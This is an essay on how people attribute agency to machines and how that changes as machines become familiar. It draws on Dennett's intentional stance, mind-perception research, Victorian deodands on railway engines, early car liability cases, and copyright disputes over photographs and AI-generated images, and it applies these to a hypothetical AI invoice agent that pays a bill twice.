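# How people's views of who acted, the machine or its operator, change as machines become familiar, and what this means for overseeing AI agents

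## What does it mean to say that a machine did something?

Agency attribution means treating a machine as the thing that acted, whether in speech, belief, behaviour or law. People have done this with railway engines, cars, cameras, autopilots and office computers, often after the machine had killed someone, made a costly mistake or produced something worth owning. The attribution is open to dispute because people build and operate every such machine. The latest disputes concern AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal with little step-by-step instruction. It matters whether people see less agency in a machine once they are used to it, because the staff who check an AI agent's work and the courts that decide who pays for its errors both rely on some view of who did what.

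Some of the disagreement is about what "the machine did it" means. It can mean that the machine was a cause of the outcome, that it acted on something like goals, that it is morally to blame, or that the law should treat it as the actor. An invented example helps to separate these meanings. A furniture maker gives an AI agent access to its mailbox, ledger and bank account, and tells it to pay suppliers on time. A timber merchant sends a bill for £4,000 and the agent pays it. A week later the merchant sends a reminder and attaches the same bill with a new reference number, and the agent pays another £4,000. The company that built the agent is its developer. The furniture maker is the deployer, the organisation that puts the machine to use and decides what it may access. The bookkeeper who supervises the agent that week is the operator. The bookkeeper rings the merchant and says, "the agent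 paid you twice".

The software was a cause, since the money would not have moved if it had not sent the second order. But the merchant's new reference number was also a cause, and so was the furniture maker's decision to let small payments go out without a second check. Saying that the machine caused something is often true, but it rarely settles who is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives the Therac-25 as a classic example of this problem. This computer-controlled radiation machine massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing, a bad interface and overconfidence in the design all played a part, and the investigators found it hard to place the blame on a single person.

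To say that the agent acted on a goal is to say more than that it caused the double payment, since a power surge could cause one without having any goal. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) sorts agency by what a system can do. Nyholm's example of the simplest kind, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a robot that roams a room looking for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. More advanced systems pursue a goal within rules, and some do so under a supervisor who can stop them. A "responsible" agent must also understand criticism of what it did, and be able to defend its conduct or change it. The invoice agent plainly pursues a goal within rules and under supervision. Whether it is also a responsible agent is less clear than it was for the self-driving cars Nyholm had in mind, because an AI agent can discuss its mistake in fluent English. It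 may or may not understand the criticism when it does so. Nyholm thinks automated cars and military robots do exercise agency, but in collaboration with people who start, supervise and manage it.

Blame is harder to establish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility require a causal connection to the outcome, the ability to know and weigh the consequences, and freedom to choose. The invoice agent meets the causal condition. Most philosophers agree that current computers are not morally responsible. Some argue that punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer, and others argue that software does not understand the information it processes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett allowed that a computer with beliefs about its own beliefs, such as the fictional HAL 9000, could be responsible. Floridi and Sanders would call a machine accountable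 but not responsible, much as people correct a dog without thinking it wicked, and they would modify or delete a machine that behaves badly. Johnson objects that this draws attention away from the people who build and use the machine. The furniture maker can take away the agent's bank access, which is the sort of censure Floridi and Sanders have in mind, without asking who granted that access.

Unpredictability also does not by itself create a responsibility gap, a case in which a machine causes harm and no person seems fairly responsible. Nyholm points out that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm can sensibly be held responsible for what it does.

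Familiarity already affects how we judge the human's responsibility. The encyclopedia retells the case of a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a piece of code that copies itself, and saw it spread much faster than expected. Worms were then so new that it was an open question whether the programmer had been negligent. Nobody would accept novelty as an excuse now. A bookkeeper could similarly say, in the agent's first month, that no one knew it would treat a reminder as a new bill. By the second year that excuse would fail, even if the agent had not changed.

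The legal claim is different again, because the law can treat something as an actor for convenience. A company can own property and pay damages without anyone supposing that it has feelings. Nyholm describes two crashes in 2016 that show how causal and legal responsibility can be separate in practice. After one of its test cars hit a bus, Google admitted that "we clearly bear some responsibility". After a Tesla in autopilot mode hit a truck and killed the man riding in it, Tesla promised better sensors but insisted that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Nyholm reads this as Tesla partly admitting that its product was a cause while denying legal responsibility.

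So the bookkeeper can say that the agent paid twice because it was trying to keep suppliers paid, and in the same call apologise for the firm's carelessness and accept that the firm must sort it out. These statements are consistent because they attribute the cause and the goal to the agent, but the fault and the duty to fix the mistake to the firm.

### Goals as a way of predicting

The best-known account of what justifies the bookkeeper's "because it was trying to" comes from Dennett (1971). In *Intentional Systems*, he asks how a person might predict the moves of a chess-playing computer. One could work from its physical state and the laws of nature (the physical stance), or from its program, assuming that every part works as designed (the design stance). The best chess programs of the day were already too complex for even their designers to predict in either way. An opponent did better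 to work out which move would be most rational, given the goals of chess and the information the computer had. Dennett calls this the intentional stance.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets this out as a procedure. We treat the thing as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. The invoice agent's mailbox holds a bill with an unfamiliar number, the ledger shows no payment under that number, and the agent's goal is to leave no supplier unpaid, so we predict that it will pay. The bookkeeper could have foreseen the mistake without reading any code. The agent's false belief that the bill is outstanding also has the kind of history Dennett says false beliefs need, since it grows out of true beliefs about what the ledger contains.

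In a slightly different case, the bank connection drops halfway through the first payment, and a badly written routine sends the order again. Reasoning about the agent's beliefs and goals would not have predicted the second payment. As Dennett says, intentional predictions assume good design and fail where the design is weak. A real malfunction, such as a broken part, can be predicted only from the physical stance. "The agent paid twice" is still true as a statement of cause, but is now doubtful as a statement about the agent's goals.

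People disagree about how much the stance commits anyone to, and Dennett's own two papers differ in emphasis. In 1971 he treats the choice of stance as pragmatic. It doesn't depend on whether the machine is conscious or a moral agent, and a person may switch freely between playing against the computer, redesigning it and repairing it. By 1981 he is arguing that anything whose behavior this strategy predicts reliably and in quantity is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". Yet the same paper applies the strategy to thermostats, and to lightning, which an electrician had described to Dennett as wanting to find the best way to ground. When someone says the agent "thought" the bill was unpaid, the words alone aren't enough to tell whether they mean as much as Dennett does in 1981 or as little as the electrician did.

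### What people see in a machine's mind

Psychologists who study mind perception ask instead what sort of mind ordinary people think a thing has. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys about 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. In each survey, the respondent compared the characters two at a time on one mental capacity, such as feeling pain, or on one personal judgement. Two dimensions accounted for 97% of the variation in the characters' ratings on the 18 mental capacities. The researchers named them Experience, the capacity to feel things such as hunger, fear and joy, and Agency, which covered self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought.

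The dimensions correlated with different moral judgements. People judged characters high in Agency more deserving of punishment if they had caused a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience), and they said they would find it more painful to harm characters high in Experience (0.85, against 0.26 for Agency). These correlations are based on 13 characters, only one of them a machine. People also chose which of two characters deserved punishment more, so a robot could rank above a frog even if nobody thought the robot should be punished.

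People tend to attribute agency to machines more than the capacity to feel. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* reports that people generally see language models such as ChatGPT as having moderate agency, more than simpler voice assistants but less than more autonomous systems, and very little capacity to feel. The ability to converse probably makes language models seem more like agents. *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs* reviews evidence that even infants treat this ability as a sign that something is an agent.

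The two dimensions may partly reflect how Gray and colleagues asked their questions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, also found two dimensions when they used the same method. When each person instead rated one being, such as a robot or a beetle, on 40 capacities, the capacities fell into three groups in all four of their studies: body, heart and mind. Mind included seeing, remembering, making choices and working toward a goal. Heart included guilt, pride, self-restraint and telling right from wrong. Gray and colleagues' Agency dimension combines planning with morality, so a high Agency score for the invoice agent could mean that people think it pursues goals, or that they think it knows it shouldn't pay twice, and only the second comes close to blame.

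### How researchers measure attributions

Survey ratings are direct and easy to collect, and they can separate the four claims if the questions are written to do so. But people may not know, or may not say, how they regard a machine. Behavioural tests avoid this problem. The classic one, from 1994, measured politeness, on the principle that people judge a performance more kindly when the performer asks them than when a third party does. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes the design. A desktop computer presents 20 facts, gives a 12-question test on them, marks it and praises its own teaching. The participant then rates the computer on 21 adjectives, either at the same machine or at an identical one in the next room. In 1994, with ten people in each group, the average rating was 5.6 at the same machine and 4.5 at the other. Heyselaar's repeat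 with 132 people gave 5.7 at both.

A gap suggests that people are being polite to the machine, but the lack of one is ambiguous. Heyselaar notes that people today may assume that all computers share data through the cloud, and so might have been polite in both rooms. Politeness is also a narrow measure, because a person can be polite to a computer and still blame its owner for everything it does.

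Court rulings carry the most weight of any attribution, but they are a poor guide to what people think. A judge applies existing rules to decide between parties, which are normally people or organisations. If the furniture maker sued the developer and won, the judge might never address whether the agent had goals. Many disputes this small would end in a refund without reaching a judge.

That leaves wording. Agentive language makes the machine the subject of an action verb, as in "the agent deleted the files", and a researcher can simply count such sentences. Anthropomorphism, the ascribing of human qualities to something that is not human, is harder to count. Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, do it with pronouns, since English uses "he" and "she" for people and "it" for things. They take a sentence, blank out the machine's name, and have a language model estimate which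 pronoun fits the gap. In its simplest form, which Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, apply to the public's metaphors for AI, the score is

A = log( P(he or she) / P(it) )

where log is the natural logarithm. Take "The agent decided to pay the invoice again", and suppose that the model gives "he" or "she" a probability of 0.06 and "it" a probability of 0.02. The ratio is 3 and ln 3 is about 1.1, so the sentence treats the machine as human-like. Equal probabilities would give zero, and swapping the two figures would give −1.1. Most technical prose sits far below that. A random sample of sentences from research papers and news headlines averaged −3.28, which corresponds to "it" being about 27 times as probable.

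Two of the paper's authors checked the score by labelling sentences themselves without seeing the results. Sentences they judged anthropomorphic were significantly more likely to score above average. But even specialists found anthropomorphism hard to judge consistently. On the random sample, their agreement was at first only moderate (a kappa of 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), and it reached 0.87 only after they discussed their differences.

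The score also has limitations. It works only in English and inherits any biases in the language model. It doesn't track agentive language closely, since the machine was not the subject of the verb in 45% of the high-scoring sentences. Denials can also score high, and one of the paper's examples begins "Large language models don't actually think". The results also depend on the cut-off. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) counts a research abstract as anthropomorphic if a single sentence scores above zero. By that rule, the share rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. This is a change in how researchers write, and it may not reflect a change in what they believe about their models.

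This last weakness is the main problem for anyone studying familiarity, because repeating a metaphor could have two opposite effects and the score would be the same for both. Cheng and colleagues, drawing on the linguistics of metaphor, think that people absorb a repeated metaphor until they stop noticing it. Repetition might just as well make the metaphor lose its meaning, so that an engineer who says "the model learns" forty times a day means nothing by it.

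## Who was blamed when trains and cars killed people?

For nearly six centuries, when an English coroner, the official who investigates sudden deaths, called together a jury of local men, the jury could name an animal or an object as the cause of the death. Lawyers called the object a deodand, from the Latin for "to be given to God". The owner had to hand it over to the Crown, or to a local landowner who held the Crown's right, or else pay what the jury said it was worth. In the 1830s juries began to name railway wagons and engines, and in 1846 Parliament abolished the rule. Railways were common by then, but the inquests and debates of those years give little support to the idea that the rule ended because people had stopped seeing the engine as the thing that acted.

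Formally, the owner's conduct was irrelevant. Lord Campbell, who led the campaign to abolish the rule, explained it to the House of Lords on 24 February 1845 (Hansard). If someone took Campbell's sword without permission and killed a man with it, Campbell would lose the sword. If a man fell from his horse into a mill-race and the mill-wheel killed him, the owners lost both the horse and the wheel. Owners lost more if the object was moving. If a man fell to his death while climbing the wheel of a standing waggon, the owner lost only the wheel, but if the waggon was moving, the owner lost the waggon, the horses and the load.

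Juries did not feel bound by such distinctions. *Searching for pigeons in the belfry*, Kirton-Darling's history of the rule's abolition, retells the case of William le Cupere, who was working on a church in Bedford in 1272 when he saw two pigeons in the belfry. He climbed a ladder into the belfry after them, fell through an opening and died the next day. The jury named the ladder and valued it at sixpence, although he was no longer on it when he fell. The same record includes a fine on the local prior for taking the ladder without permission. Kirton-Darling suspects that the jury used the ladder to punish the prior.

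### Two railway inquests

The traditional account is that deodands flourished in the Middle Ages, faded away and came back with the railways. The apparent decline may partly reflect gaps in the records, since historians have found valuable awards in eighteenth-century Yorkshire. But the sums did rise sharply in the railway era. In 1833, in the first recorded railway case, a train of three sand wagons killed a girl called Jane Hazell, and the jury set a deodand of £2 on one wagon and its sand. By 1841, as Kirton-Darling notes, a law magazine was reporting awards of £500, £800 and £2,000.

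The largest of these deodands was probably the £2,000 that an inquest jury put on the engines after a collision between them killed two men at Harrow, near London, in 1840. The Spectator reported the inquest that December. A stoker who had jumped clear testified that the driver, Joseph Simpson, saw the red light ahead but shut off only most of the steam. Simpson had once before ignored a red stop board and driven over it. The jury found that Simpson, who also died, had murdered the other man. It also blamed the directors for keeping a reckless driver in service and giving printed instructions to men who could not read.

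The verdict treated the driver, the machines and the company differently. By Campbell's account of the law, the findings against the driver and the machines should not have been combined, because a deodand did not apply where there had been a murder. The agent of the local lord of the manor attended the inquest and immediately claimed the £2,000. The coroner, Thomas Wakley, who was also a member of Parliament, knew that the award might not stand and had several lawyers, including the Attorney General, check the paperwork. Wakley later told the Commons that the company took the case to the Court of Queen's Bench, which declared the document worthless (Hansard, 22 July 1846).

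Early on Christmas Eve 1841, a Great Western Railway goods train from London ran into earth that had slipped down the side of a cutting at Sonning, near Reading. The company had put its third-class passengers in trucks between the engine's tender and the heavy goods wagons, which crushed them when the engine came off the rails. Eight people died at the scene and a ninth in hospital. Many of the dead were stonemasons on their way home for the holiday.

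The first jury returned a verdict of accidental death and put a deodand of £1,000 on the engine, the tender and the carriages. The coroner would not give the jury's reasons, but they came out later. The jury thought the company deserved "great blame" for putting the passengers so near the engine and should have kept a better watch on the cutting. Isambard Kingdom Brunel, the company's engineer, had testified that the front was the safest place for passengers, because other trains sometimes ran into luggage trains from behind. A second jury, which considered the ninth death, also called it an accident, but added £100 because it thought a watchman could have prevented it. Neither jury said anything was wrong with the engine, which was named Hecla.

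Any money would have gone to Robert Palmer, the lord of the manor. *The Times* reported that friends of the nine dead would receive £100 each, and some of them wrote to Palmer asking for it. He replied in the newspaper that it was doubtful whether the deodand belonged to him, and too early to say who would get the money. Queen's Bench then overturned the awards. Kirton-Darling reports that the company's accounts show no payment to Palmer, but do show that it paid hospital bills for the injured.

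Bereaved families had no other legal remedy. According to Hansard, on 21 February 1842 a member of Parliament asked whether the government meant to change a law that let people claim for injuries on the railways but gave nothing to the families of those who died. The Attorney General replied that he knew of no such plan. In October 1841 an accident on the Brighton line had injured a Dr Carpue and killed his servants. Carpue sued the company and won, according to a newspaper report reprinted in Cuckfield Connections' *1842* (2020). The servants' families could not have brought the same claim.

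### Was the engine ever guilty?

Some scholars compare the deodand to the old European trials of animals, and see both as a way for a shaken community to name a wrongdoer and cast it out. Kirton-Darling accepts that the symbolism may be similar but thinks the comparison is misleading. The object was one part of the jury's account of how the person had died. Nobody charged it, and the inquest did not set out to decide its guilt. An ox that had gored someone was not slaughtered, and the owner often paid a sum and kept the property.

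The best evidence that railway juries were blaming the owner is Campbell's complaint about them. He told the Lords that juries found a deodand when they saw gross neglect, but not when the owner was blameless. This went against the written rule, under which the owner's innocence was no defence. If the jurors had blamed the engine itself, it would not have mattered how careful the company had been. Campbell wanted the law abolished, so he had a motive to make juries seem to disregard it, but the reasons given at Harrow and Sonning fit his description.

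One small case comes closer to disapproval of a machine. In 1840 a steam carriage belonging to Sir George Cayley hit a bank in a London street while swerving to avoid a boy. It became unmanageable and ran into a silversmith's shop, and the man guiding it later died from a leg wound. The Spectator reported that the jury put £10 on the carriage to show its disapproval of "the use of such carriages on common roads". Steam carriages were new to the roads, and the jury was objecting to steam carriages in general rather than to one owner's carelessness. But it was still objecting to people's decision to use them.

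In the terms of the invoice example, these juries attributed the cause to the engine and the fault to the company, and they used the finding about the engine to penalise the company. The method was clumsy because the size of the award depended on the value of the object rather than the harm, as the Attorney General objected in Parliament on 11 August 1846 (Hansard). In theory, a cheap cart could kill a whole family and cost its owner only a few pounds. A court that fined the furniture maker the price of its AI agent's licence would have the same problem, since that price is unrelated to how much money the agent can lose.

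Inquest juries are the closest this evidence comes to ordinary opinion, but they are not very close. They were small groups of men who had just viewed a body. A deodand was their only way to make a company pay, so a jury that put one of £1,000 on an engine may have had no view about engines.

### The exchange of 1846

Campbell introduced two bills together, one to abolish deodands and the other to let families sue. He had said in 1845 that he would not support the first without the second, because the fear of a deodand made coach owners and railway directors more careful. Lord Denman, the Lord Chief Justice, called deodands "the only security now against death being caused by reckless conduct", according to Hansard for 7 May 1846, so he thought the right to sue had to begin when they were abolished. In the final Commons debate, J. S. Wortley argued that deodands gave the poor cheap and ready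 compensation, and that the new law would leave them suing a railway servant with no money. He lost by 51 votes to 6, and both bills became law in August 1846.

Most complaints about the deodand were practical. The amounts were arbitrary, Queen's Bench quashed nearly every large award, and the awards that survived went to the Crown or a landowner. Campbell also mocked the rule as a relic. The Crown had once spent the money on masses for the dead person's soul, which he thought absurd in a Protestant country. Kirton-Darling argues that reformers objected more to the freedom of juries than to the idea of a guilty object, and points out that Parliament could have kept the deodand and turned it into a payment to the family.

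There is also no sign in the record that growing used to engines had anything to do with it. Campbell spoke of stage-coaches and railways together, and coaches were already familiar. Juries had long been naming coaches, horses and carts when these killed people. The railways added rich owners and a large number of deaths.

Railway companies gained from the abolition of the deodand, since angry local juries could no longer order them to pay unexpected sums such as £2,000. Kirton-Darling cites the historian Elisabeth Cawthon, who describes employers, lawyers and judges privately pressing Parliament to abolish it. Campbell, however, expected the railways to fight his bills. Hansard records him warning on 24 April 1846 that a single company was said to command eighty votes in the Commons. Both accounts could be true, because a company might well want to end deodands but also fear claims from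 widows.

Families gained the right to sue, but many could not use it because they had to prove negligence and financial loss in an expensive court, and the law recognised only certain relatives. Workers' families did especially badly, because judges held that an employee had accepted the dangers of the job by taking it. The families of railway passengers did better, and companies complained that juries were too generous to them. Campbell had hoped for something like this, and told the Lords that jury awards to families would teach careless companies "a proper lesson" (Hansard, 21 August 1846). The Crown, the lords of manors and the city of Liverpool, which had petitioned against the bill, lost an occasional source of income. Inquest juries, the only ones on which working-class people could sit, lost their power to make a company pay.

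### Ships as defendants

The law still treats ships as actors, though they were familiar long before trains existed, which suggests that familiarity alone doesn't end the habit of treating things this way. Under admiralty law, the branch of law that deals with shipping, someone who suffers loss in a collision can bring a claim against the vessel itself. The court can have the ship arrested in port and sold to pay the claim.

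The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes discussed this alongside the deodand in *The Common Law* (1881). In one of his examples, a leased ship called the Ticonderoga was entirely at fault for a collision. The owner had no control over the ship and did not employ the crew, so the owner was not personally liable, but the injured party still had a claim on the ship. Holmes thought that rules of this kind began in a desire for revenge on whatever had done the harm, and that people directed it at ships more than at other objects because ships seem so alive. He also gave a more practical explanation, that the rule had lasted because a ship's owner may live abroad, beyond the reach of the court, while the ship is in port.

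Holmes doubted that this was how the rule began, but it is a good reason for keeping the rule. A judge who acted on it could order the arrest of a ship without supposing that the ship had meant any harm. The same reason did not support keeping the deodand, because the company that owned the engine was in England and Parliament could let people sue it directly. The two rules also applied in different waters. Campbell explained that if a man fell from a ship and died in fresh water, the ship and its cargo became a deodand, but that there was no deodand in salt water.

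### "Mere" machines

Books and newspapers offer a different kind of evidence, because their writers did not have to decide who should pay. *Stop Press! The Living Machine* (Wilson, 2023) summarises a study in which historians, linguists and data scientists assembled a large collection of digitised nineteenth-century books and newspapers, mostly from the British Library. A keyword search finds every use of "machine" but does not show whether the writer is treating the machine as alive. The team therefore trained a version of BERT, a language model that learns to predict missing words from their context, on nineteenth-century books so that it would follow the usage of the period. They used this model to look for figurative expressions with no fixed wording.

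They found plenty of writing that gave machines human features, and also writing that compared people to machines. Surprisingly, a word count showed that "mere" was the fifth most common modifier of "machine". Wilson says writers used "mere machine" very widely to express contempt both for machines and for people who behaved like them.

Calling something a "mere" machine suggests that somebody had thought more highly of it. Some uses of the phrase were also about people, as when a writer complains that a clerk has become a mere machine. The phrase is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that the public saw no agency in machines. Halamek (2021), in *Mechanical Transformations*, gives examples of both seeing agency in machines and treating them as mere tools. In 1803 Dorothy Wordsworth watched a steam pump at a Scottish mine and wrote that it was impossible not to credit it with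 "some faculty of intellect". In 1831, shortly after farm labourers had rioted and smashed threshing machines, Charles Knight published *The Results of Machinery*, which presented steam machinery as one more useful tool, like the wheel or the plough. Halamek argues that Knight and other friends of industry wrote this way to calm the public, discourage machine-breaking and keep the government from regulating factories.

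So calling a machine a mere tool could be an argument made by people with something to gain, and we cannot tell from the phrase whether readers agreed. The word "machine" also covered more than engines and looms. Living with Machines' *What was a machine?*, which comes from the same project, notes that newspapers of the time used it for weighing scales and prams. Most importantly, the ranking pools many decades of text, so it cannot show whether "mere" became more common as people got used to machinery. Wilson reports that the team also trained models on separate periods and could see new words replace old ones. The same approach could test whether machines came to seem less alive.

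### Cars and their drivers

In the early years of the car, an American court directly considered whether to treat cars as things that act. On a September evening in 1905, children were skating on Washington Street in Atlanta when Percy Pybus, a nineteen-year-old with no licence, drove a car in among them at speed and killed a boy named Branch Lewis. The car belonged to Martin Amorous, whose son had let Pybus take it from the garage where it was kept. Lewis's mother sued Amorous and the two men who ran the garage.

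Her lawyers argued that Pybus had been the defendants' agent, meaning someone who acts on another's behalf, and that a car belonged in the same class as a ferocious animal, so its owner had a special duty to keep it under control. In *Lewis v. Amorous*, Judge Powell (1907) rejected both arguments. He held that letting someone take a car out for fun does not make that person your agent. He also wrote that people had to fear not the cars but "the ferocity of those who drive them". Powell joked that few judges in Georgia could afford a car, but that those who had ridden in cars knew how often they failed to move at all.

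Finally, the lawyers compared the case to ones in which children were hurt playing on a turntable that a railway had left unguarded. Powell answered that Pybus was a responsible adult, so the legal cause of the death was his choice to drive recklessly rather than the decision to leave the car where he could take it. The mother lost the case, but Pybus had already been convicted of involuntary manslaughter.

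Most people would now call Powell's view of the car sensible, but its effect was the opposite of what happened at Sonning, where naming the engine was a way to reach the company that owned it. In Atlanta, denying that the car was like a dangerous animal helped to release its owner and left the mother with a claim against a nineteen-year-old. This is close to what Wortley had feared for the victims of railway accidents. Seeing less agency in a machine can move responsibility to the person operating it, rather than to the people with the most control over it or the most money.

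The law could have been different. Powell accepted that cars are dangerous when running, and noted that a British act of 1903 could in some circumstances hold a person responsible for permitting the misuse of a car, but Georgia had no such statute. Later courts treated parts of the ruling negatively, so it is better evidence of how one court reasoned in 1907 than of what American law became. Still, it counts against the simple view that people see agency in machines while the machines are new, because cars were a novelty in Atlanta and the court saw no agency in them. Powell also assumed that there was a driver to blame, so driverless cars reopen the question of who is responsible.

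The public argument took longer to settle. The historian Peter Norton writes in *Fighting Traffic* (2008) that in the early 1920s many people in American cities saw the street as a place to walk and play, and the car as a deadly intruder. Newspapers printed cartoons of cars as monsters. In 1923 campaigners in Cincinnati forced a vote on requiring every car to have a device that limited it to 25 miles an hour. Car dealers and motoring clubs organised against it, and voters rejected it.

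After that, Norton argues, the motor industry and its allies worked to change who looked careless. They popularised the term "jaywalker", in which "jay" meant a country bumpkin who did not know how to behave in a city, and they backed local rules that confined pedestrians to crossings. An industry association offered newspapers ready-written accident stories, which tended to fault the pedestrian. Researchers have since used crash reports to test whether such wording changes readers' minds. Blame settled on reckless drivers and careless pedestrians, and people paid less attention to how fast manufacturers had built cars to go. This helped the industry and motorists who wanted clear roads, but pedestrians, especially children, lost their claim to the street.

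Norton's account is mainly about organised groups that wrote ordinances, editorials and press releases. In the same years, millions of Americans bought their first car, which gave them reasons to stop thinking of cars as killers. Some must have changed their minds because driving became ordinary, and others because a campaign persuaded them. Nobody was running opinion surveys that could have distinguished the two groups.

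## Who was the author when machines began to make pictures and text?

When a machine makes something valuable, people compete for credit instead of trying to escape blame, and how they describe the machine's part again affects who gets paid. Copyright law has dealt with this since the nineteenth century. It gives a work's author the exclusive right to copy it, so anyone may copy a picture that has no author. A printer who wants to sell someone else's picture therefore has a reason to argue that it is only the product of a machine.

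### The portrait of Oscar Wilde

In January 1882 Oscar Wilde posed for Napoleon Sarony, a New York photographer. The Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company copied one of the portraits and put 85,000 prints on sale. Sarony sued and won $610. The company appealed, arguing that Congress had no power to protect photographs because the Constitution mentions only the "writings" of "authors" and a photograph has no author.

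The U.S. Supreme Court's *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Company v. Sarony* (1884) sets out the company's argument. The company accepted that a good deal of invention had gone into photography, and that anyone who improved the camera or the chemicals on the plate could patent the improvement. But once the equipment existed, it argued, taking a picture was a manual operation with no room for originality. Light carried the sitter's features to the plate, it said, and the best photograph was the most accurate one. The company only had to show that no person was the author, so it never claimed that the camera was.

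Justice Miller, writing for the Court, used a dictionary definition of an author as "he to whom anything owes its origin". He noted that Congress had protected maps and charts since 1790, and had probably left photographs out of its early acts only because they did not yet exist. He then relied on the trial court's findings that Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen and arranged the costume and draperies, set the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted. In Miller's view, these choices made Sarony the author.

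Miller said the Court was not deciding whether ordinary photographs have authors, but he allowed that the company's argument "may be true in regard to the ordinary production of a photograph". The government did not examine works before granting copyright, so a photographer whose claim was disputed would have to prove in court that the picture was original.

He also discussed *Nottage v. Jackson*, an English case from the year before. The owners of a London photography business had arranged to photograph the Australian cricket team and sent an employee to do it. The owners registered themselves as the authors and later sued over pirated copies. They lost, even though they had commissioned the photograph and held the negative, because the judges held that the author was the man who took the negative. One judge said that the author was the "effective cause" of the picture, the person who had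 put the players in position.

### Computers as typewriters

In 1965 the US Register of Copyrights asked whether a machine rather than a person had "conceived and executed" some works made with computers. Congress set up the National Commission on New Technological Uses of Copyrighted Works (CONTU) to study this and other questions. Its *Final Report* (1978) found no reasonable basis to think that a computer contributes any authorship. According to the report, the computer, "like a camera or a typewriter, is an inert instrument" that does only what people direct it to do.

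The commission thought it obvious that the author was the person who used the computer. Whoever wrote the program or supplied the data was not an author of the result, just as a novelist is not the author of a translation of the novel. The user still had to put in at least minimal creative effort when producing the work, so nobody could own "2 + 2 = 4", whether they wrote it with a computer or a pencil.

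The Register had raised the possibility of machine authors in 1965, and the commission rejected it in 1978, partly because of "society's experience with the computer". This looks like people seeing less agency in a machine once they were used to it. But the commission also cited a letter written that February by John McCarthy, who directed Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, for the view that computers able to create works independently were too speculative to consider. So it may simply have been describing what the computers of 1978 could do. An image generator that adds details nobody asked for fits that description much less well.

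### How much does the user have to choose?

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applied the old rules to these systems. The Office had received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on whether copyright could cover AI output. It concluded that, with the technology then generally available, writing a prompt (the user's instruction to the system) was not enough to make someone the author of the result.

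To illustrate the point, the Office asked Google's Gemini for a professional photo of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt also specified fog, lighting, lens format and "highly detailed wood". The picture had the cat, the glasses and the pipe but not the detailed wood. The system supplied the cat's breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, it got a very different cat.

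The Office compared the user to someone who commissions an artist. American courts have held that a client who gives detailed directions, but does not control how the artist carries them out, has supplied only ideas, which copyright does not protect. A client can be the author if the other person's work is close to transcription, as one court found in the case of a man who told a printer in detail how to rescale and relabel a set of maps. In the Office's view, current image generators do far more than transcribe. Rewriting the prompt repeatedly does not help the user's claim, because each result is still left to chance and effort alone does not earn copyright protection. Picking the best result is not authorship either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, compared this to a shopper who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset and finds one in a gallery.

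Some comments took the opposite view. The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag argued that a person whose prompt is detailed enough for the output to reflect their own conception should count as its author. Others pointed out that Jackson Pollock could not control exactly where his paint landed, and that a wildlife photographer who leaves a camera running does not decide when an animal will walk past. The Office answered that authorship depends on control, and that an author can have enough control without being able to predict the result. Pollock chose the colours and layers and made every movement himself, and the photographer chose the angle, place and exposure.

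*Copyrightability and Artificial Intelligence* (Authors Alliance, 2025) quotes an example from the Copyright Office's own manual. Ten members of a photography club photograph the Washington Monument on the same afternoon, and the Office would register all ten pictures even though some are remarkably similar. It therefore now accepts the sort of ordinary photograph whose status Miller left undecided. Someone who spends a day refining a prompt still can't own the resulting picture, even though pointing an automatic camera at a monument is enough to own a photograph.

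The camera precedent establishes that a person can use a machine and still be the author. It gives much less support to the prompt writer, because Sarony won by showing that he had personally decided what was in the picture. Even the club member with the automatic camera decides where to stand and when to press the button, which largely determines what the photograph shows. The cat prompt left far more undecided. The prompt writer is more like the London owners in *Nottage*, who said what they wanted and left someone else to produce it. Unlike the prompt writer, the owners had sent a man, who could be the author in their place.

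The distinction is still a fine one, and the Office expects that it may change. It said that better tools might one day give users enough control to count as authors, but that systems that automatically rewrite a user's prompt could reduce that control. The Office also protects some works in part. The artist Kris Kashtanova drew a mask with roses by hand and had an AI system turn it into a realistic image. The Office registered the parts of the drawing still visible in the result, but not the realistic face and lighting that the system added.

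Users have an even weaker claim to authorship when an AI agent does the work. Suppose the furniture maker tells its agent to put pictures of a new chair in the catalogue, and the agent writes the prompts, compares the results and uploads the pictures it chooses. By the Office's reasoning, the pictures themselves would probably have no author, so a rival could copy them.

### A machine named as the author

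In 2019 Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, applied to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He listed the Creativity Machine, an AI system he had built, as the author and himself as the owner, and wrote that the picture was "created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused, citing *Sarony*. Thaler objected that opinions "from the Gilded Age" could not settle the status of computer-generated works.

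Burrow-Giles had credited the machine for the picture so that nobody would own the copyright, and Thaler credited his machine so that he could own a copyright himself. Both stood to gain from how they described the machine, as did the supporters of industry who called steam engines mere tools.

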